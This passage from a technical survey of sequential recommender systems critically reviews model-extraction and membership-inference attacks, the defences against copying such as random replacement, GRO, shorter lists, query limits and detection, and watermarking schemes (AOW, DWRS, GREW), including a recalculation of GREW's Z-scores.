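The paper's detailed evidence that the changes look natural comes from one MovieLens user, number 1638, who mostly watched films from the 1990s. The target film was *Montana* (1998). Ten of the 11 entries that the new method added were from the 1990s, compared with five for the 2021 method, which also added films from 1933, 1934 and 1935. On that measure, the new history looks more plausible. The paper also criticizes the older method for including *Montana* three times. But the new method includes *Montana*, *King of New York* and *Music of the Heart* twice each, so it adds fewer different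 films (eight compared with nine).

Data from one user can't show that the method evades detection, even though the abstract claims a better "evasion rate". Measuring that rate would require running a detector on many altered and unaltered histories and reporting how often it misclassified each kind.

### Was this person in the training data?

Membership inference matters most when being in the training data is itself sensitive. If a recommender was trained on patients' treatment records, anyone who learns that a person's data were in the training set can infer that the person was probably a patient. People could also use the technique to check whether a company trained on their data without permission.

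Models often respond slightly differently to records they trained on than to new ones, for example by predicting them with more confidence. A top-k list hides most of this difference, so an adversary might want a copy of the model. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced ME-MIA, an attack that first copies the target and then examines the copy for signs that a record was in the target's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists the copy's scores, the ranks of items and the similarities between items among these signs. ME-MIA also has a data-free version.

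The data-free version could well be weaker, because its copy learns only from made-up histories. The copy can pick up traces of a real customer only if they appear in the target's recommendation lists for those histories. It could learn the target's general recommendation patterns very well and still miss such traces.

The best-known results come from attacks that don't copy the target. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2021) trained a shadow recommender on their own data. They knew who was in its training set, so they could train a classifier to tell members from non-members by their recommendations. In the best case, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.987.

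However, their non-members received the most popular items. Telling a personalized list from a best-seller list is much easier than detecting whether a model was trained on someone's history. The assumption that non-members receive only popular items is especially doubtful for sequential recommenders, because SASRec can personalize its list for any history, including that of a customer who opted out of training.

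Chi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Shadow-Free Membership Inference Attacks*, found that an attack based on shadow training often did no better than guessing when the adversary knew neither the target's architecture nor the distribution of its training data. Against three sequential models, its accuracy ranged from 40% to 67%, in most cases because it labelled nearly everyone a member. A newer shadow attack was 87% to 98% accurate in five of its six tests, but only 34% accurate in the other.

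Their own method checks whether a person's recommendations are closer to their history or to the list that an account with no history receives. It needs neither a shadow model nor a copy. Its accuracy was 81% for BERT4Rec, 98% for GRU4Rec and 99% for Caser, a convolutional model. It relies on the same assumption that non-members get popular items, so these figures may also reflect personalization more than membership in the training data.

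An accuracy of 81% can be misleading when few people are members. Against BERT4Rec, the method identified 67.5% of members and wrongly flagged 5.9% of non-members as members. If 100 of 10,000 people are members, it finds about 68 of them and wrongly flags about 584 others, so about nine out of ten people it flags are not members. He et al. therefore recommend reporting how many members an attack finds when it wrongly flags only 0.1% or 1% of non-members.

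An owner can run a fairer test than an outsider because the owner knows who was in the training data. The owner could exclude a random group of existing customers from training, then query both the target and the copy with histories from excluded and included customers. If the target's lists alone separate the two groups as well as the copy's scores do, extraction does not increase the risk of revealing who was in the training data.

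## Changing or limiting the recommendations to spoil a copy

An adversary learns from the same lists that customers use, so most ways of spoiling a copy also make the service a little worse. Researchers have tested few defences on sequential recommenders, and no published test appears to involve an adversary who knows about the defence and adapts to it. These are the owner's main options:

| Measure | What the owner does | Price for ordinary users | Tests on sequential recommenders |
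|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | Swaps a tenth of the listed items for random ones | About one irrelevant item in ten | One target on one dataset |
| GRO | Trains the target to give lists that mislead a copy | Less accurate recommendations | One type of target on three datasets |
| Shorter lists | Returns, say, 10 items instead of 100 | Less to browse | Copying tested, price not |
| Query limits | Caps the requests per account | Heavy users reach the cap | Only tests of smaller budgets |
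| Detection | Blocks or misleads suspicious accounts | Some real customers get flagged | None |

Image classifiers are easier to protect this way because their owners can distort the smaller probabilities without changing the top label, which is all that most users want. *Model-Guardian* (2025), a defence for image classifiers, is still designed for targets that return probabilities. Zhang and Chen point out that such methods don't carry over to recommenders, which return only rankings. Customers can see any change to a ranked list that an adversary can see.

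### Replacing a tenth of the list

The simplest defence comes from *LLM4MEA*. For every list of 100 items, the service picks ten and replaces them with random items from the catalogue. The researchers tested this with a NARM target trained on Beauty:

| Source of histories | Agreement@10, no defence | Agreement@10, defence | Recall@10, no defence | Recall@10, defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.6% | 35.6% | 47.0% | 36.5% |
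| DFME | 32.1% | 32.3% | 36.4% | 36.0% |
| LLM4MEA | 63.9% | 44.8% | 46.7% | 39.7% |

The defence clearly harmed the two better copies. DFME's loss treats every listed item as a real recommendation, so a random nail file in fifth place trains the copy to rank it above everything from sixth place down. With ten replacements, about 19% of the pairs of neighbouring items on a list contain at least one random item.

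DFME's copy was no worse with the defence than without it, perhaps because the random items increased its coverage of the catalogue enough to make up for the noise. DFME builds its histories from the target's lists, which normally leave out most of Beauty's products. If a tenth of each list is random, so is about a tenth of each history. Over 5,000 sequences of 50 items, that makes about 29,500 random draws, including the first items, which is enough to cover 42% of the catalogue instead of 9%. This explanation assumes that the adversary collected the histories while the defence was on, which the paper doesn't specify.

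The paper also doesn't specify whether it compared the copies with the altered lists or the original ones. Even a perfect copy would match only about 90% of an altered list. That could explain about six points of the 27-point drop for random histories, but not the rest.

The defense reduced the Agreement@1 of LLM4MEA's copy only from 49.6% to 42.9%, and that copy was still closer to its target than DFME's copy of the undefended model. In 2021, less accurate copies of Beauty models were good enough for manipulation, so an owner can't assume that 45% agreement is safe.

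*LLM4MEA* calls the effect on the recommendations "slight" but does not report measuring it. Each item has a 10% chance of being replaced with a random product, so as a rough estimate, Recall@10 over the full catalogue should fall by about a tenth. About two-thirds of customers would see at least one random product in their top ten. For a large shop, losing a tenth of its successful recommendations could cost more than a rival's copy would.

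An owner who replaces items only below the top ten, where few people look, still gives the adversary an unaltered top ten. If hardly anyone looks at the lower items, it would be simpler not to send them.

### Training the target to mislead a copy

*Gradient-based Ranking Optimization* (GRO), which Zhang and Chen describe as the first defence against extraction for recommenders, changes the model itself. The owner wants two things at once:

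minimize (target's error on real choices) − (copy's error on the target's lists),

where the adversary trains the copy to make its own error as small as possible. The owner can't see the adversary's copy, so GRO trains a stand-in next to the target. The stand-in has the target's architecture and learns from the target's top-k lists with DFME's loss. Zhang and Chen call it the "student".

The owner then needs to know which changes to a list would hurt the stand-in most. Normally a gradient would show this, but a list of whole items doesn't allow small changes. GRO therefore rewrites the list as a table of zeros and ones, called a *swap matrix*, with a row for each place and a column for each item in the catalogue. Suppose a catalogue has five films and the target returns *Terminator 2*, *RoboCop* and *Predator*:

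| | *Dumbo* (ID 1) | *Predator* (ID 2) | *RoboCop* (ID 3) | *Terminator 2* (ID 4) | *The Thing* (ID 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second place | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Third place | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stand-in's score | −0.5 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Multiplying the three rows of zeros and ones by the ID numbers gives 4, 3, 2, which is the list. Multiplying them by the stand-in's scores gives 2.0, 2.3 and 0.8, the scores of the three films in the target's order. GRO uses these scores to calculate the stand-in's loss. With margins of 0.75 for ordering and 1.5 for inclusion, and *Dumbo* as the unlisted film in every comparison, the loss is 1.25. Most of this comes from the stand-in ranking the first two films in the wrong order.

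The entries in the matrix are ordinary numbers, so GRO can calculate how the loss would change if any of them rose slightly. It then builds a new matrix by putting a 1 at the largest gradient in each row. In the example:

- First place goes to *Dumbo*. The stand-in should give this place a high score, and *Dumbo* has the lowest.
- Second place stays with *RoboCop*, whose high score makes the ordering mistake as large as possible.
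- Third place goes to *Dumbo* again, because the stand-in's score for this place was already too low.

This misleading list would raise the stand-in's loss from 1.25 to 6.55. But no service can show *Dumbo* twice on one list, and someone who likes *RoboCop* probably doesn't want *Dumbo* at the top. So GRO only pushes the target towards the misleading list, using the *swap loss*:

swap loss = 1/k × Σ max(0, tᵢ − t′ᵢ + m).

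Here tᵢ is the target's score for the film it currently lists in place i, t′ᵢ is its score for the film that the misleading list puts there, and m is a margin. If the target scores its three films 9.1, 9.0 and 4.2 and *Dumbo* 0.3, and m is zero, the swap loss is (8.8 + 0 + 3.9)/3, or 4.23. Training reduces the loss by raising the score of *Dumbo* and lowering those of *Terminator 2* and *Predator*. If the loss reached zero, Zhang and Chen's analysis implies that *Dumbo* would come first and *RoboCop* second. Another film, most likely from the original list, would fill third place.

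The full training loss is

target's usual loss + stand-in's loss + λ × swap loss.

The usual loss trains the target to recommend the films that people really chose, and λ sets the weight of the swap loss, which opposes it. The extra gradients make training slow, so Zhang and Chen first train the target normally and then continue with GRO. Afterwards the owner discards the stand-in and deploys the target.

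In the formulas, each item's gradient within a row is the stand-in's score for that item multiplied by the same number, so the largest gradient always belongs to the item that the stand-in scores highest or lowest in the whole catalogue. Apart from ties, a misleading list of 100 places therefore contains at most two different items. Zhang and Chen don't discuss this limit. They present repetition as a possibility rather than the normal case, although one item takes the first, second and fourth places in their illustration.

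For each history, GRO pushes up one or two items, and one of them may be an absurd recommendation. The items change as the stand-in learns, and the usual training loss may keep the worst of them off the list. The paper doesn't include any lists from a protected target, so an owner who tries GRO should check some before deploying the model.

### How GRO did in tests

Zhang and Chen protected BERT4Rec targets on MovieLens-1M, Steam and MovieLens-20M, a larger film dataset with 138,493 users and 18,345 films. They attacked each target with DFME, using 3,000 sequences and lists of 100, and measured accuracy over the full catalogue. They compared their defence with shuffling each list and reversing it. They plot their results without printing the values, so readers can see which result is higher but not by exactly how much.

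On both film datasets, GRO kept the target more accurate than shuffling or reversing the lists did, and produced the least accurate copies. On Steam, the target protected by GRO did slightly worse than one with shuffled or reversed lists, but GRO was the only defence that worked. With the other two, the copy was about as accurate as the target or better.

Shuffling probably failed on Steam because it leaves the same 100 games on the list. The copy can still learn which games belong there, and a game that belongs near the top will appear on many similar lists. The adversary also has no reason to shuffle the copy's recommendations, so only the owner's customers get shuffled lists.

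It is hard to judge how much GRO reduces accuracy on Steam. Zhang and Chen call the loss an "acceptable sacrifice", but shuffling is a very weak baseline for short lists. Shuffling the 100 recommendations puts the game a customer wants in the top ten only 10% of the time, even if the target had ranked it first, but leaves the hit rate for all 100 places unchanged. Accuracy slightly below that of shuffling would be disastrous at K = 10 but might be tolerable at K = 100.

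GRO also worked when the adversary trained a NARM while the stand-in was still a BERT4Rec, so owners don't seem to need to guess the copy's architecture correctly. With NARM copies of the Steam target, GRO preserved the target's accuracy about as well as the simpler defences did, or slightly less well.

Tuning λ is a practical problem. The best value was 0.1 for MovieLens-1M, 1 for MovieLens-20M and 0.001 for Steam. Zhang and Chen found no obvious relationship between λ and GRO's performance, though the best λ was close to the final size of the swap loss in each case, a pattern they leave to future work. Until someone confirms it, an owner has to train several versions of the target, attack each one, and weigh the damage to the copy against the damage to customers' recommendations. This would take a lot of computation for a service that retrains its model every night.

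Because the paper doesn't report Agreement, it is unclear how much GRO would hinder someone who wants to manipulate the target.

### When the adversary knows about the defence

Adversaries may know about a published defence, so a fair test lets them adapt to it. Random replacement looks weak under such a test. If the service draws new random items for every request, an adversary can send the same history three times and trust any item that appears in the same position at least twice. Only about 3% of positions would stay unclear, though the adversary would need three times as many requests.

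*ADAGE* (2025) tested this idea on graph neural networks, which classify the points in a network, such as papers linked by citations. ADAGE protects them by changing some labels at random or adding noise to the outputs. The defence still worked when the adversary repeated each query up to 200 times and averaged the answers, but the copy improved at 1,000 repetitions. *ADAGE* suggests adding the same noise each time a query is repeated, so that averaging can't remove it.

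A recommender could calculate the random replacements from the user's history, so that the same history always gets the same list. But an adversary who builds a history item by item also gets lists for nearly identical histories, and a product that appears on one list but not the next may well be one of the random ones. An owner should check whether removing such products makes the copy accurate again before relying on fixed noise.

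GRO changes the target model itself, which then gives the same list every time, so an attacker has no random noise to average away. Its weakness may be the choice of loss. Zhang and Chen used DFME's loss to train both the stand-in and the adversary's copy, so they tested GRO against the same kind of training it had learned to disrupt. Later attacks by Wang and colleagues and by Zhang, Li and colleagues used other losses, but neither team appears to have tested an attack on a target protected by GRO. *LLM4MEA* doesn't appear to include such a test either.

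The stand-in also learns from the real histories that the owner used to train the target, while a data-free adversary sends made-up histories. GRO evidently misled copies trained on DFME's histories, but nobody has reported whether it also misleads copies trained on random ones.

An owner could test both gaps without inventing a new attack. They would need to extract a protected target with random, self-generated and mixed histories, train each copy with two or three losses, and report the best copy instead of the average.

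### Lessons from images and graphs

Recent tests on other kinds of model suggest that small changes to the output do little to spoil a copy. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) tested only defences that change a small share of the answers from image classifiers that return just a label. In most cases the copies got no more than 1% worse. The paper concludes that no current defence of this type stops such attacks. A top-k list contains more information than a single label, so recommenders may be even harder to protect.

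More noise doesn't necessarily stop copying either. In *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025), the target gave random answers to 10% of queries, the same share as in LLM4MEA's defence. With only 100 queries, one method still produced a copy that was 89.0% accurate on the Physics dataset, compared with 96.0% for the target. On the Reddit dataset, the same method reached only 28.6% but a different one reached 70.1%, so an owner who had tried only the weaker attack would have thought the model safe.

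Withholding information can even make a copy more faithful. *GraphIP-Bench* (2026) compared several defences for graph neural networks and found that most did not reduce fidelity. On one dataset, returning only the top label instead of all the scores raised fidelity from 63.1% to 71.6%, apparently because the scores were noisy and had made the copy harder to train. The only defence that reduced fidelity consistently was one that redirects the copy's gradients, which is similar to GRO, and it did so only on two datasets where the target was already fragile. GRO's results come from one type of target and may also not apply to others.

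### Returning fewer items

Shortening the lists is probably the easiest defence for a service that sends more items than it displays. If a page shows ten products, the server doesn't need to send 100. *LLM4MEA* tested lists of 10 to 200 items using NARM on Beauty. Both accuracy and Agreement rose with the length of the list, so the lower-ranked items evidently helped the copy.

The position-weighted attack would probably suffer too, since the places below the top ten supplied about three-quarters of its training weight.

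A short list should also make self-generated histories worse. Cutting the list from 100 items to 10 leaves the adversary a tenth as many items to choose from at each step, which would probably increase exposure bias. Random histories would avoid this problem, but each request would still provide less data for training the copy.

Moderately shortening the recommendation lists may achieve little. The attack in *Few-shot Model Extraction Attacks against Sequential Recommender Systems* still worked with 50-item lists and gained only modestly from longer ones. However, its adversary had a tenth of the real data, which may have made the attack less dependent on the lists. An owner whose data hasn't leaked might benefit more from shortening them, but the two papers can't be compared directly.

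Limiting the number of recommendations shown affects ordinary users little if they rarely scroll past the first screen, as *LLM4MEA* assumes. It affects them more on services where people browse for a long time. A "show more" button or an endless feed also defeats the limit, because an adversary can collect ten pages of ten items and rebuild the full list. The owner has to cap the total number of items shown for each history, not just the number on a page. Some film services would then have to tell viewers after 30 suggestions that there are no more.

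### Limiting queries

A limit on requests has the same problem as a short list, because a limit strict enough to slow an adversary much also annoys customers. If a service allowed each account 50 lists a day, an adversary with 5,000 accounts could still collect all 250,000 lists for a copy of a Beauty model in one day, but a customer who opened 60 product pages while looking for a present would reach the limit.

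Per-account limits work best when accounts are hard to create. Charging a subscription fee or verifying each new customer's phone number adds far more to the cost of opening 5,000 accounts than to the cost of opening one. Either measure would probably drive customers away from a shop that lets people browse without logging in.

Smaller query budgets make copies worse, as the tests with 500 to 5,000 sequences showed, but the copies can still do harm. *Green-Red Watermarking for Recommender Systems* therefore treats copying as a threat even under strict query budgets.

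A limit might still help another defence. When Zhang and Chen attacked a MovieLens-1M target with 1,000 sequences, reversing the lists spoiled the copy about as well as GRO did. With 5,000 sequences, reversing no longer protected the target. The extra lists seem to have let the copy learn which films belong together despite the wrong order. GRO worked better than shuffling in both attacks, so it may depend less on a limit. Reversing is a poor choice anyway, because it ruins the recommendations for customers and an adversary who notices it can read the lists backwards.

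### Detecting made-up histories

Zhang and Chen regard detection and altered outputs as the only two generally effective defences, and consider both risky. Detectors for image classifiers flag inputs unlike the training data, such as a picture of random dots sent to a model that identifies birds. A purchase history is harder to judge, because a customer who buys nappies, whisky and a chess set may be an adversary drawing items at random, a new parent buying Christmas presents, or several people sharing an account. An adversary can also change the pattern of queries once a detector starts to recognize it.

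The methods that generate an attacker's histories leave statistical traces, even though a single history may look innocent. One trace is how often the next item comes from the list just recommended. With DFME, every item after the first does, while random histories on Beauty have about a 0.2% chance of this at each step. The public datasets suggest that real customers fall somewhere in between, since their next product is outside the NARM target's top 100 at least half the time. Customers on a live site can more easily click the items they are shown, so the owner would need to measure the normal range there.

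The position of each choice is another clue. DFME draws uniformly from 100 places, so only a tenth of its choices come from the top ten, whereas real people mostly click near the top. LLM4MEA shuffles each list before the language model chooses, so its choices should be spread in a similar way. An adversary could imitate normal clicking, but would then see fewer unusual items and might end up with a worse copy. It is unclear how much worse, though favouring the higher places hardly affected DFME in 2021.

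Even a good detector would flag many real customers. Suppose a service has a million real customers and an adversary runs 5,000 fake accounts. A detector that catches 90% of the fake accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the real ones would flag 4,500 fake accounts and 10,000 real customers. Most shops would lose more than they gained by blocking every flagged account.

A milder response reduces the harm to customers who are wrongly flagged. *Model-Guardian* trains its detector on a mixture of real and synthetic images, then adjusts the classifier's answers based on each user's past queries. A recommender could likewise give flagged accounts shorter lists or a few random items, so these customers would get worse suggestions but could still shop.

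The few-shot paper left the detection of unusual users to future work in 2024, and no later study appears to report how many extraction accounts a detector catches on a sequential recommender. Owners are well placed to measure this because they already have real histories and can produce made-up ones by attacking their own model. They should train the detector on some attack methods and test it on others, because an adversary may well use a method absent from its training data.

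## Proving that a copy was taken

A watermark is a hidden pattern that an owner builds into a recommender and can later look for in other people's models. It can provide evidence of copying but doesn't prevent it. The owner has to be able to query the suspect model, so a watermark might expose a rival who runs the copy as a public service, but not someone who keeps it private to plan a manipulation. Researchers have found traces of watermarks in copies made with DFME, but the published scores for the newest method make its evidence look much stronger than it is.

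### A sequence that nobody would choose

Zhang, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Recommender Systems*, train the target model to memorise an implausible sequence of items, a method they call *autoregressive out-of-distribution watermarking* (AOW). The owner first trains a clean model and picks a starting item, such as the film with the fewest ratings. The owner gives this item to the clean model, draws the next item at random from the 100 that the model ranks lowest, and repeats the step with the extended sequence until it is long enough. The owner then adds many copies of the sequence to the training data (604 for MovieLens-1M, a tenth of the number of users) and trains the model again.

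Suppose the sequence is *Montana*, *Dumbo*, *Psycho*, *Rocky*, *Fargo*. To test a suspect, the owner checks how high it ranks each film after the ones before it:

| Films sent | Film to look for |
|---|---|
| *Montana* | *Dumbo* |
| *Montana*, *Dumbo* | *Psycho* |
| *Montana*, *Dumbo*, *Psycho* | *Rocky* |
| *Montana*, *Dumbo*, *Psycho*, *Rocky* | *Fargo* |

An independently trained model is unlikely to recommend *Dumbo* after *Montana*. If it ranked the MovieLens catalogue at random, each of the four films would have a 0.3% chance of reaching the top ten, and the chance of all four doing so would be less than one in ten billion. As a control, Zhang, Long and colleagues trained five clean models with different random seeds, made ten sequences from each, and tested these on the other models. The other models never ranked the expected film in their top 100 when the sequences used films from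 the bottom 100, but did so 34% of the time when the films came from the top 100.

The watermark barely affects the recommendations customers receive. For BERT4Rec on MovieLens-1M, it lowered Recall@10 over the full catalogue from 20.2% to 19.7%, while the GRO defence lowered it to 18.1%.

The researchers then copied the watermarked BERT4Rec targets with DFME, using 3,000 sequences. These are the shares of watermark items that the copies ranked first and in their top ten, when the watermark began with the least popular item:

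| Dataset | 5 items, first | 5 items, top ten | 20 items, first | 20 items, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 26% | 100% | 0% | 11% |
| MovieLens-20M | 74% | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| Steam | 25% | 100% | 0% | 69% |
| Beauty | 25% | 75% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's claim of more than 75% Recall@10 after distillation holds for the five-item watermark but not for the longer one. A five-item watermark gives the owner only four predictions to check, so the 75% on Beauty means the copy got about three right.

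With so few predictions, chance can change the result a lot. In another test, the researchers continued training a watermarked MovieLens-20M model on made-up histories. The five-item watermark kept all its top-ten hits when the new histories amounted to 1% or 10% of the original number, but kept 74% of them at 5% and 23% at 20%.

Surprisingly, the watermark survives copying even though the adversary doesn't know the sequence. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) tested hidden triggers in classifiers, and extraction erased them every time because the adversary's ordinary queries were never close to the triggers. DFME's queries may come closer because each history starts with a random item. With 3,000 histories on MovieLens-1M, the chance that at least one starts with *Montana* is about 58%, and the target then returns a list with *Dumbo* at the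 top. On Beauty, the chance is only about 5%, which may be why the watermark was weakest there. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because a two-item watermark also survived on Beauty.

### Marking the data

*Data Watermarking for Sequential Recommender Systems* (2024), by the same team, protects a dataset rather than a model. Its method, DWRS, inserts three unpopular items in a fixed order into the histories of 1% of users, or about 60 people on MovieLens-1M. Where possible, it avoids placing the same items next to the watermark twice, so that a model trained on the data links the three items to each other and not to their neighbours. To test a suspect model, the owner adds the first two items to the end of ordinary histories and checks whether the third appears in its recommendation list.

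A SASRec model trained on the marked MovieLens data ranked the watermark's third item in its top ten for 99.7% of histories, while clean models almost never did. A copy made with DFME did so for 29.5%, still far above the clean level. But all these histories test the same three items. An independently trained model that happened to link those items would probably do so for many histories, so thousands of hits are closer to one piece of evidence than to thousands. Testing several separate watermarks would give stronger evidence of copying.

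A variant of DWRS lets a single customer mark their own history with 10 or 20 unpopular items so they can later check whether a model was trained on it. The researchers did not test whether this watermark survives when the model is copied.

The DWRS test also measured a copy's accuracy over the full catalogue, which is rarely done. The target's Recall@10 was 27.0% and the copy's was 22.1%, so the copy kept 82% of the target's recall, compared with an average of about 94.5% under sampled evaluation in 2021. Zhang, Long and colleagues call the loss fatal for a commercial recommender, but the copy might still be useful to a rival with no recommender of its own.

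### A small boost for secret items

GREW, the method in *Green-Red Watermarking for Recommender Systems*, puts a faint watermark in ordinary recommendations instead of hiding a strong one in a single sequence. The idea comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), in which a secret key divides the vocabulary into green and red words and the model slightly favours the green ones. The text looks normal to readers, but someone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the green words. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) found that other models fine-tuned on such text pick up detectable traces of the watermark. According to *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), a watermark can also pass to a model that learns only from another model's scores.

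GREW adapts this to recommendations as follows:

1. The key sets a random direction v, and each item gets a position c = e · v / √d, where e is its embedding and d is the number of values in it. Similar items get similar positions.
2. The key and the person's history together determine a shift s between 0 and 1. An item is green if |sin(2π(c + s))| is at most 0.5, which makes about a third of items green. *Jaws* may be green for one viewer and red for another.
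3. Only green items that the model already ranks highly, for example in its top 100, get a boost. A green *Dumbo* stays at the bottom of a horror fan's ranking.
4. The boost gets smaller when the model is confident. GREW multiplies it by −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ / ln K, where pⱼ is the probability of item j among the top K. If three films are equally likely, this factor is 1. If one has 98% and the others 1% each, it is about 0.1.
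5. To test a suspect, the owner works out which items are green for each history and counts them in the suspect's lists.

Suppose the target gives *Terminator 2* a score of 9.1, *RoboCop* 9.0 and *Predator* 4.2, the last two are green, and the boost is 0.2. *RoboCop* moves up to first place with 9.2, while *Predator* stays third with 4.4.

The GREW paper uses one symbol for both the threshold in step 2 and the share of green items, and gives its value as 0.5 in one place and 0.33 in another. The threshold is almost certainly 0.5 and the resulting share is a third, because a threshold of 0.33 would make only 21% of items green.

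On MovieLens, GREW lowered Recall@10 over the full catalogue by less than 0.1 points for BERT4Rec and SASRec and by 1.3 points for NARM. Although SASRec's recall barely changed, the green share of its top 20 rose from 34% to 59%, or about five more green films per list.

### Does the watermark survive copying?

*Green-Red Watermarking for Recommender Systems* tested both AOW and GREW against DFME and reports that AOW's signal mostly vanished while GREW's survived. These are its verification scores for the copies, using only the first item on each list:

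| Target | AOW: MovieLens, Steam, Beauty | GREW: MovieLens, Steam, Beauty |
|---|---|---|
| BERT4Rec | 26%, 25%, 25% | 96%, 100%, 100% |
| SASRec | 0%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| NARM | 0%, 0%, 24% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

This seems to contradict the AOW paper because the scores for AOW and GREW measure different things. GREW's score is a confidence, 1 − P, where P is the chance that the lists of a model that isn't a copy would contain at least as many green items. AOW's scores for BERT4Rec match the original paper's Recall@1 to the second decimal place, so they are the shares of watermark items that each copy ranked first. The same copies ranked 100%, 100% and 75% of the watermark items in the top ten.

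A recall of 26% means that the copy ranked about one of the four absurd films first. A model that ranked films at random would do this about 0.12% of the time, so the equivalent confidence is 99.9%, higher than GREW's 95.9% in the same row.

The GREW paper also cites a 20-item AOW watermark whose items never ranked first in a MovieLens copy. In the original AOW results, that copy still ranked 58% of the watermark items in its top 100, compared with about 3% for random ranking. The zeros for SASRec and NARM are a more serious problem for AOW. Zhang, Long and colleagues say their SASRec results resembled those for BERT4Rec but don't report them, and the GREW paper gives no top-ten figures for SASRec or NARM.

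GREW also made the copies less faithful. Agreement@10 fell from 0.424 to 0.326 for the SASRec copy and from 0.498 to 0.419 for the BERT4Rec copy. The paper presents this drop as a second line of defence, but a rival might not mind it, at least with BERT4Rec, because the copy's sampled Recall@10 was slightly higher with the watermark (77.1%) than without it (75.4%). DFME was weaker here than in 2021, when its SASRec copy reached an Agreement@10 of 0.662, so these results don't show how the watermark would affect a well-trained copy.

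### Checking the Z-scores

The owner's test asks whether a suspect recommends more green items than chance would explain:

Z = (p − g) / √(g(1 − g) / N),

where N is the number of items counted, p is the share of them that are green, and g is the share expected without a watermark. If g is one third and 400 of 1,000 items are green, Z is about 4.5. The GREW paper requires a Z above 4. By the calculation in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, an innocent model should exceed this about three times in 100,000.

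GREW's 95.9% confidence corresponds to a Z-score of only 1.7, and about one in 24 models that weren't copied would score that high. The same test reached 99.65% confidence with the top five items and 99.94% with the top ten, but those Z-scores are still only 2.7 and 3.2. The copy's score is high enough to pass when the owner can see its top 20 items, but many web pages don't show that many.

The Z-scores for the top 20 have another problem. These are the MovieLens figures for the targets, with the last column recalculated from the published counts:

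| Model | Green share, clean | Green share, GREW | Published Z, GREW | Z of the clean model against 33% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT4Rec | 29.9% | 45.0% | 114 | −22.8 |
| SASRec | 33.9% | 58.7% | 182 | 6.9 |
| NARM | 32.2% | 54.9% | 86 | −2.9 |

The paper gives the expected green share as 33%, but it calculates its Z of 182 for the watermarked SASRec using the clean model's own share, 33.93%. Using 33% would raise that score only to 190, but it would also produce a false positive for the clean SASRec, which has no watermark. Over 120,800 items (20 for each of 6,040 viewers), the clean model would score 6.9, which is above the threshold of 4 and above the scores of both copies (5.06 for BERT4Rec and 6.47 for SASRec). Against exactly one third, it would still score 4.4.

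An owner can measure the green share of their own clean model, but they can't know what share the suspect would have if it were innocent. If they used a clean BERT4Rec's share as the baseline for an innocent SASRec, the SASRec's Z would be about 30.

Assuming that the copies' scores also use the clean models' green shares and the same number of items, the copies' green shares were only 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points higher than the clean models'. The watermarked targets' shares were 15 and 25 points higher, so less than 5% of the effect carried over. The BERT4Rec copy would have a green share of about 30.6%, below the clean SASRec's, so no single cut-off could separate copies from innocent models. The researchers also copied targets without a watermark, but they don't report those copies' green shares, which would be the natural baseline.

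So little of the watermark may have carried over because the colours change with the user's history. Each film should therefore be green about equally often, and a copy that learns general patterns will average most of the boost away. A fixed set of green items would probably leave a clearer trace, but it would always favour the same products, which GREW deliberately avoids because someone could notice.

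The Z-test also treats each item as independent evidence, but GREW tends to give similar items the same colour, so a list of 20 horror films may be mostly green or mostly red. Correcting for this divides the Z-score by √(1 + 19r), where r is the average correlation between the colours of two items on a list of 20. A correlation of 0.1 would reduce the copies' scores to 3.0 and 3.8, both below the threshold. The SASRec target would still score about 41 even if each list counted as a single item, so the target clearly carries the watermark.

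Correlation within lists doesn't fully explain the clean BERT4Rec's low share, which is too far below a third even if each list counts as one item. The shifts in step 2 may be unevenly spread, for example because similar histories get similar shifts.

Text watermarks have a related problem. In *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) ran Z-tests on 100,000 Wikipedia texts with ten different keys and got far more false positives than the theory predicts. One reason is that repeated phrases get the same colours each time. They brought the false positive rate close to the theoretical rate by using an exact test and counting each repeated combination of words only once.

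A recommender's owner could instead repeat the count with thousands of random keys. If the suspect model is not a copy, the real key is equivalent to a random one, so its count should be no more extreme than the others. This test needs no new queries and automatically accounts for correlated colours. To match the threshold of 4, the real key's count would have to be more extreme than the counts for about 30,000 random keys.

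### What an owner would have to show

The owner first has to collect the suspect's recommendations, which can be as much work as extraction itself. Entering the full histories of all 6,040 MovieLens viewers on a website would take about a million clicks, whereas checking a five-item AOW watermark takes four clicks. However, the watermark uses unpopular items, which may be missing from the suspect's catalogue, or the suspect may stop recommending items that hardly anyone chooses.

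A judge would also want to know that the owner did not invent the watermark after seeing the suspect model. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) requires the owner to make a *cryptographic commitment* in advance. The commitment is a timestamped code calculated from the model and the watermark, so a judge can later check that neither has changed. With GREW, the owner would commit to the key and the item embeddings, since the test needs both.

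A timestamp doesn't prevent every false claim, because a dishonest owner can prepare a test that flags almost any model as a copy. Liu and colleagues did this for image classifiers, using slightly altered pictures that many models misclassify. With the threshold set halfway between the scores of independent and copied models, their false claims succeeded under all six schemes they tested, even against the model behind Amazon's Rekognition service. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports that false claims also succeed under three methods that identify a model by its existing behaviour instead of a watermark.

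Many film recommenders would continue *Alien* and *Aliens* with *Alien 3*, so an owner could register that sequence and falsely accuse almost anyone. A judge should therefore check that an AOW sequence consists of unlikely items. Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge train several independent models and reject the claim if the test flags them too. For GREW, these models should include different architectures, since the clean models' green shares differ by four points.

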